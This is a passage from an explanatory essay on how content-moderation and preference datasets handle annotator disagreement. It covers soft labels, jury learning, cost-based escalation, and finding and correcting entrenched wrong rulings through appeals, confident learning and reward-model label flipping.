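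The predicted spread is also hard to interpret. Suppose answer A has an average of 2, answer B has an average of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model then predicts that 76% of people will prefer A. Doubling all four numbers leaves that prediction unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that choices between answers cannot determine which set of numbers is right, so a spread of 2 has no fixed meaning.

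Their solution is to add a rough rating of each answer, such as bad, normal or good. The share of people who rate an answer at least normal and the share who rate it good together determine the average and standard deviation of its score. Suppose normal starts at a score of 1 and good at a score of 3. If 84% of people rate the answer at least normal and 16% rate it good, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the average is still 2 but the standard deviation is 2.

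Fang and colleagues report better reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets. However, they took the rough ratings from other reward models and AI judges, because existing datasets rarely include such ratings. Human ratings would be a better test, because one machine's score for an answer does not show how many people would call it good. The spread that the method recovers may therefore not measure disagreement among people.

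### Jury learning

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps track of who disagreed. The model learns to predict how each annotator would rule on a new case, much as Venire predicts the votes of individual moderators. The developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, six of them from the group a comment targets. The system predicts the jurors' votes and combines them.

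Who sits on the jury can change the result. Suppose members of the targeted group make up 10% of the annotators, 80% of them would remove a certain comment, and 30% of everyone else would. Across all annotators, 35% favor removal, so the comment stays up. On a 12-person jury with six members of the group, the expected number of votes for removal is 6.6, so the comment is removed.

An ordinary dataset also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label it. Jury learning makes the choice of jurors visible and lets the company change it without collecting new labels. Dana's dislike of "touch grass" would also count as only one predicted vote and would no longer decide most of these cases. But the jurors' votes on a new comment are predicted without asking them, and if the data contain few rulings by members of a group, the predictions may be little more than a stereotype of how that group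 votes. The company also has to store who made each ruling, which creates privacy risks, and somebody still has to decide who is on the jury.

### The system still has to act

When reviewers disagree about a post, the company still has to leave it up or take it down, but it can make that decision after training. It can then base the decision on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, which a verdict stored in the training data cannot reflect.

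Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives a simple set of costs. Leaving up a toxic comment costs 5, removing a harmless one costs 1, and sending a comment to a person costs 0.5. The share of people who call the comment toxic stands in for the probability that it is. For a comment that 30% of people call toxic, the expected costs are:

- leave it up: 5 × 0.3 = 1.5
- remove it: 1 × 0.7 = 0.7
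- send it to a person: 0.5

Human review has the lowest expected loss. If the company had stored only the majority's verdict of "harmless", leaving the comment up would have seemed to carry no risk. If the company later decides that a wrongful removal is five times as bad as a missed toxic comment, leaving it up has the lowest expected loss, at 0.3. The company can use the same soft label under both policies without relabeling the comment.

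Yadav acknowledges that treating the share as a probability is a choice. When half the raters call a joke toxic, the dispute is over values, and no later evidence will show that one half was mistaken. The calculation gives the company a consistent way to act, but it doesn't determine whose values should count.

### Disagreement that is only error

Another objection to keeping every split is that some dissenting labels are mistakes. In the retests described earlier, people contradicted themselves, and a soft label records a wrong click as if it were an opinion.

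*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four annotators, because one dissenter among three might have clicked the wrong button. It cites an estimate that two annotators are perhaps 100 times less likely than one to make a random mistake on the same item. Four annotators can split 2–2, which wrong clicks rarely cause. But a lone dissent among four is no more trustworthy than one among three. If 1% of clicks are wrong, an item on which all annotators actually agree gets exactly one false dissent 2.9% of the time with three annotators and 3.9% with four. The rule also shrinks the dataset, since only 2,467 HelpSteer2 samples met it.

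Occasional errors distort soft labels less than one might expect. Suppose each reviewer reverses their intended ruling 5% of the time. The share who appear to choose removal is then

$$0.95\,s + 0.05\,(1-s)$$

where *s* is the share who meant to. An observed split of 70–30 corresponds to a real split of about 72–28. If people reversed themselves 20% of the time, which is roughly what the three-day retest implied, the real split would be about 83–17. The majority stays the same in both cases, but at the higher rate a good part of the apparent controversy is noise. A company that knows its reviewers' error rate from repeated items can correct for it, at least on average.

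Deleting a label makes sense when there is evidence of a mistake, such as a failed attention check or an annotator who withdraws the ruling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) goes further and reverses suspect labels. Disagreement alone is weak evidence of a mistake, because it occurs just as readily when both reviewers have understood the case.

### Confidence and human disagreement

Collecting several rulings per post is expensive, so a company might instead use a model's uncertainty as a sign that people would disagree. Yadav tested this on 142,658 online comments, each rated by several people. The paper does not name the model, but describes it as a cheap commercial one that returns a probability instead of text. Yadav counted a probability near 0.5 as low confidence.

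The model's uncertainty had almost no correlation with human disagreement (−0.04). Its AUROC for identifying the most disputed quarter of comments was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the AUROC was 0.56, slightly better than guessing. The model gave one sarcastic comment about women a 96% probability of being toxic, although only 40% of people had called it toxic. Yadav warns that the model can be more confident about comments that people disagree on more, but the main results mostly show that its confidence is uninformative about disagreement.

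Software that classifies a divisive joke with high confidence will not escalate it to a reviewer, so no new ruling will record the disagreement and the earlier ruling can become entrenched. A filter that relied on the same confidence would keep the joke in the training data as a clear case.

Yadav also got better results by having the model estimate the answers to six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat, an insult or obscene, and measuring how uncertain the model was across them. The AUROC rose to 0.75, but it fell to 0.52 on a hate speech dataset, probably because the questions no longer matched what people were disagreeing about.

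Escalating comments based on uncertainty about the main question still saved more money. With Yadav's costs, removing a comment that divides people evenly has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as human review, so escalating it saves nothing. A company that escalates to reduce costly mistakes will therefore choose different posts from one that wants people to decide contested cases.

The link between confidence and disagreement is weak in some models but stronger in others. A simple word-based classifier, trained only on majority verdicts for these comments, had an AUROC of 0.70, and specialized toxicity models did about as well or better on the smaller set. These models had seen many similar comments with different verdicts, and may have learned from them where reviewers disagree. Before a company uses confidence to find contested posts, it needs to test its own model on a sample with several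 human rulings per post.

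## Can an entrenched ruling be found and reversed?

A company can reverse a mistaken ruling in a match bank by deleting the entry. If the company has already trained a model on the ruling, it has to correct the label and retrain, or work around what the model learned. Either way, it first has to find the ruling, and the methods for finding rulings tend to pick out unpopular ones, which are not always the wrong ones.

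### Deleting an entry and retraining a model

Deleting an entry from the bank stops the software from matching new copies of the image. It doesn't restore posts that were already removed or lift the penalties on the people who posted them. If the company also used the automatic removals as training labels, a classifier may keep removing the image after the entry is deleted.

With a trained model, the result depends on how the company corrects the labels. Dana, the moderator who removes every "touch grass" comment, made 70 of the 100 rulings on them. Her colleagues removed 3 of the other 30. Once the company notices her habit, it has several options, all of which require retraining:

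| Correction | Removals in the data | New score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 of 100 | 0.73 |
| Delete Dana's 70 labels | 3 of 30 | 0.10 |
| Have colleagues rule again on her 70 comments | About 10 of 100 | 0.10 |
| Reverse all 70 labels | 3 of 100 | 0.03 |
| Keep her labels and add 58 new rulings by colleagues | About 79 of 158 | Just under 0.50 |

Deleting her labels gives the same score as reviewing the comments again, without any extra reviewing, but leaves only 30 rulings. Reversing her labels goes too far, because her colleagues would have removed about seven of the 70 comments. Adding new rulings barely gets the score below the cutoff.

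While it prepares a new model, the company can send every comment containing "touch grass" to a human reviewer. That works immediately, but only for comments that use the exact phrase. The old model still scores a comment that says "go outside for once". Any other model that learned from the faulty classifier's decisions needs correcting too.

### Clusters of successful appeals

A few appeals can expose a bad bank entry. Suppose one appeal in 20 normally succeeds, and four of the first five appeals against matches to one image succeed. If the appeals were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 33,000 cases. A bank with a million entries would produce about 30 false alarms, few enough for people to check. By this standard, Meta had enough evidence against the Colombian police cartoon's entry long before the 215th appeal.

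The Oversight Board said that frequent reversals on appeal should immediately trigger a review of the banked item. It was also concerned that Meta did not measure the accuracy of its banks for each content policy.

Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a page updated in June 2023, that most banks already had automated alerts for unusual numbers of appeals. Staff who receive an alert review the item and, if it is harmless, move it from the bank to an "ignore" bank of harmless items. Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement on a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, provided that a large enough share of appeals succeed. It was also starting to test a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to look for patterns in the causes of wrongful matches.

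The Board had also asked for a time limit on removing harmless items once they are flagged. Meta said that for some established banks, teams pull out items with high appeal rates within 48 hours for potential review. Correcting an item may take longer. Meta said that deadlines would probably remain specific to each bank. It declined to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that figures for individual banks could confuse people because later steps may catch a bank's mistakes.

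In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta lists its work on the time limit as partly implemented and complete. It also says it still uses a system that automatically identifies banks that may be producing wrongful matches. The Board has since asked for a similar system for flags, emblems and other symbols linked to dangerous organizations, and Meta was still assessing whether that is feasible.

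Outsiders cannot easily check how well these repairs work. In another case, the Board had asked Meta to publish the share of automated removals that human reviewers later reverse. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta classed this as long-term work and said it was preparing an overview of enforcement accuracy to share confidentially with the Board.

Appeals outside the company can also help identify wrong rulings. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) records over 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025, more than three quarters of which overturned the platform's decision. Like other appeal figures, this is not an error rate for moderation as a whole. An outside decision corrects the training data only if the platform traces it back to the stored label and changes that too.

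### Conflicting labels and blind re-review

If nobody appeals a mistake, finding it requires searching the stored labels. One way to do this is to group near-identical cases and look for conflicting rulings. The "touch grass" comments would stand out, and a record of who made each ruling would show that nearly all the removals were Dana's. The search can't show which ruling is right, and it misses any mistake that all the reviewers made.

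Another way to find wrong rulings is to have people rule again on a sample of stored cases without seeing the first ruling. One contrary opinion is weak evidence. If every reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a stored label that one new reviewer contradicts is equally likely to be right or wrong. If two new reviewers both contradict it, the chance that it is wrong is 90%, and if three do, about 99%. These figures are too high if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

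A company can also look for unreliable reviewers instead of unreliable rulings. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, simulated a classifier that received one correction per document from a pool of five users. Some users answered at random, and others consistently confused certain categories. The program gave each user a trust score:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\text{labels that matched the classifier's}}{\text{labels the user provided}}$$

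After three rounds, the program stopped learning from users with low scores, which improved its later performance. However, the researchers had first trained the classifier on correct labels. A classifier that had already learned Dana's habit would give her a high score on "touch grass" comments and her colleagues a low one. The filter also applied only to new feedback, so the program never removed the effect of the bad labels that the classifier had learned from in the first three rounds.

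### Labels that a model finds improbable

Confident learning finds suspect labels by comparing each one with a model's prediction. *Confident Learning* (2019) presents the method as a way to estimate how often each kind of label is wrong. It has five steps:

1. Score every case with a model that did not train on it. For example, split the data into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every case has a score.
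2. Set a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability that the model gives that label on cases that carry it.
3. For each case, see which label's threshold the model's probability reaches. If it reaches more than one, take the most probable label. If it reaches none, leave the case out of the count.
4. Scale the counts to match the number of stored labels of each kind.
5. Rank the suspect cases, then delete them or send them to a person.

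The count in step 3 is

$$C_{ij} = \text{number of cases labeled } i \text{ with } \hat{p}(j) \ge t_j$$

where $\hat{p}(j)$ is the model's probability for label *j* and $t_j$ is that label's threshold. Separate thresholds help when a model is generally less sure about one label than another.

Suppose a company has 300 posts labeled "remove" and 700 labeled "keep", and the thresholds are 0.70 for removal and 0.85 for keeping. The counts might look like this, with the scaled figures in brackets:

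| Stored label | Model confident in "remove" | Model confident in "keep" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | 160 (240) | 40 (60) |
| Keep | 10 (14) | 490 (686) |

The method estimates that 60 of the "remove" labels and 14 of the "keep" labels are wrong, or 7.4% of all labels. The company would then look first at the posts labeled "remove" to which the model gave the lowest probability of removal.

Researchers differ on what to do with labels flagged as likely errors. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes confident learning as a way to exclude them from training. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used it to choose which labels humans should review. Human review is safer for moderation, because when rulings conflict, the method can flag the correct one as the error.

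With the thresholds above, it would do so in Dana's case. A model trained on a random selection of the labels gives "touch grass" comments a removal score of about 0.73, which passes the threshold for "remove", so the method flags the 27 comments that Dana's colleagues kept. If the company deleted those labels, every remaining label on "touch grass" comments would match Dana's habit of removing them.

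The company could prevent this by splitting the data by reviewer, which requires a record of who made each ruling. A model trained only on the rulings of Dana's colleagues would give these comments a 90% chance of being fine. That passes the threshold for "keep", so the method would flag Dana's 70 removals instead.

Splitting by reviewer doesn't protect a minority spread across the whole team. In the earlier example of the reclaimed word, where 80% of reviewers would remove the post, the model gives removal a probability of 0.80, and the method flags every "keep" ruling as a likely error. The method estimates how stored labels relate to *true* labels, so it treats each case as having one right answer. Automatically deleting the flagged rulings would therefore erase the minority's rulings whether or not they were mistakes.

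### Labels that two reward models reject

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, a project that cleaned 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, used two reward models to find suspect labels. It trained one, the "gold" model, only on choices that people had verified, and the other on labels from AI judges that had seen examples of verified choices. The project kept a pair's original label when both models agreed with it and flipped it when both disagreed.

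The researchers then asked people to judge random samples of the kept and flipped pairs. The table shows how often they agreed with the result, including for filters that used other models:

| Reward models used | Agreed with kept labels | Agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models | 71% | 60% |
| AI-judge model only | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model only | 84% | 88% |
| AI-judge and gold models | 86% | 92% |

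*Skywork-Reward-V2* doesn't give the number of pairs that people judged, so the margins of error are unknown. If the 92% held for all 14 million pairs that the project discarded, flipping them all would create about 1.1 million labels that people would disagree with.

Flipping a label is riskier than deleting the pair because a wrong flip adds a new error to the data, which deletion can't do. When the older models flipped 100 labels, people rejected about 40 of the results. This may be why *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of methods for cleaning preference data, found that removing unreliable labels worked better than flipping them. Flipping could still be worthwhile with a filter as accurate as Skywork's.

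The Skywork result provides little evidence about whether a company should overrule human reviewers this way. The large-scale filter ran on pairs that people had not originally labeled, because the project had moved all human-labeled pairs to an earlier stage. The 92% therefore mostly measures how well the filter corrected labels made by AI or other automatic methods.

It also doesn't rule out the loss of valid minority rulings. If people split 70–30 on a pair and the stored label reflects the minority view, about 70% will approve of the flip. An average approval of 92% suggests most flipped pairs were clearer than a 70–30 split. But the remaining 8% could include reasonable minority preferences as well as mistakes by the filter, and the study did not separate them.

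### Models retrained on corrected labels

Skywork's researchers also measured what happened to reward models after they corrected the labels. At each stage of the project, they trained models on the original labels, on the labels that passed the filter, and on the filtered labels plus the rejected pairs with their preferences flipped. They repeated the last two without human guidance, using only AI judges and a reward model. The table shows average benchmark scores after eight rounds of cleaning:

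| Correction | Original labels | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human guidance | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Without human guidance | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

With human guidance, flipping the suspect pairs scored 2 to 5.2 points higher than removing them at every stage. Without it, flipping scored lower than removal at seven of the nine stages. This fits the idea that flipping works only when the filter is accurate. Most of the benchmark labels were not made by people, so the scores may not measure how well the models match human preferences.

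Another experiment from the project suggests that a second look helps more when reviewers have more information than the first ones had. Starting from a model that scored 71.0, the researchers added data that people had checked in one of three ways. When the checkers saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. When they had AI-written notes on the task and on what to look for, it rose by 1.1. When they followed a full protocol that included search engines and other tools, it rose by 3.2. Each method was used on a different group of pairs, but models trained on the three groups before the checks had scored within 0.6 points of each other.

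Other studies found that models improve after data cleaning. Djuhera and colleagues selected pairs from five datasets by combining a reward model's scores with ratings of the prompts. Their mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset but gave better results on key benchmarks. They found that filtering on only one signal was not enough. They also removed redundant pairs and poor prompts, so the gain doesn't show that fixing wrong preferences helped. In the RLTHF experiment described earlier, reversing suspect labels also improved results, though only slightly on summaries.

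These studies measure general performance. None corrects a known bad ruling, retrains the model and checks whether it now treats similar cases differently. A benchmark score could rise while the classifier kept removing "touch grass" comments. *Clean First, Align Later* also judges cleaning methods by the models trained afterwards, because preference data have no ground truth to check the corrections against. It suggests a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels.

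### Records that make repair possible

A company that stores only the text and the verdict can correct a ruling it has already found, but can't easily trace related ones. Each additional record allows a different repair:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Reviewer, stored as a code | Find all of Dana's rulings on the same phrase |
| Version of the guidance | Relabel rulings made under a rule that has since changed |
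| Model suggestion the reviewer saw, with its version | Find labels that may repeat a faulty model's verdict |
| Data each model trained on | Identify the models that need retraining |
| Later reversals | Keep an overturned ruling out of the next training run |
| Original ruling, after any correction | Undo a mistaken correction |

A recent Tencent project keeps several of these records for images. *WeVisOne-VL* (Liang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that locates objects in pictures and the collection of over 100 million annotated images behind it. The team records the source of every annotation so that it can trace and regenerate the affected labels when it finds a defect. Each data release also records which version of the model exposed each error and how the team reviewed and revised the label.

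When the model's prediction differs from a label, the team reviews the label before deciding whether to change it. If the label is sound, it stays, and the example may be used more often in training. This gives unusual but correct labels some protection, unlike a filter that deletes any label to which the model assigns a low probability. The team excludes cases it can't resolve, which makes sense for locating objects, but in moderation it would remove the contested cases.

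Liang and colleagues also keep near-duplicate images in the same part of the data and set aside a fixed collection for checking each new version. After correcting Dana's labels, a moderation company could similarly hold back some "touch grass" comments that her colleagues had judged and test the retrained classifier on them. If near-copies of those comments were also in the training data, the classifier could pass by memorizing them, so the test wouldn't show whether it had stopped removing new "touch grass" comments.
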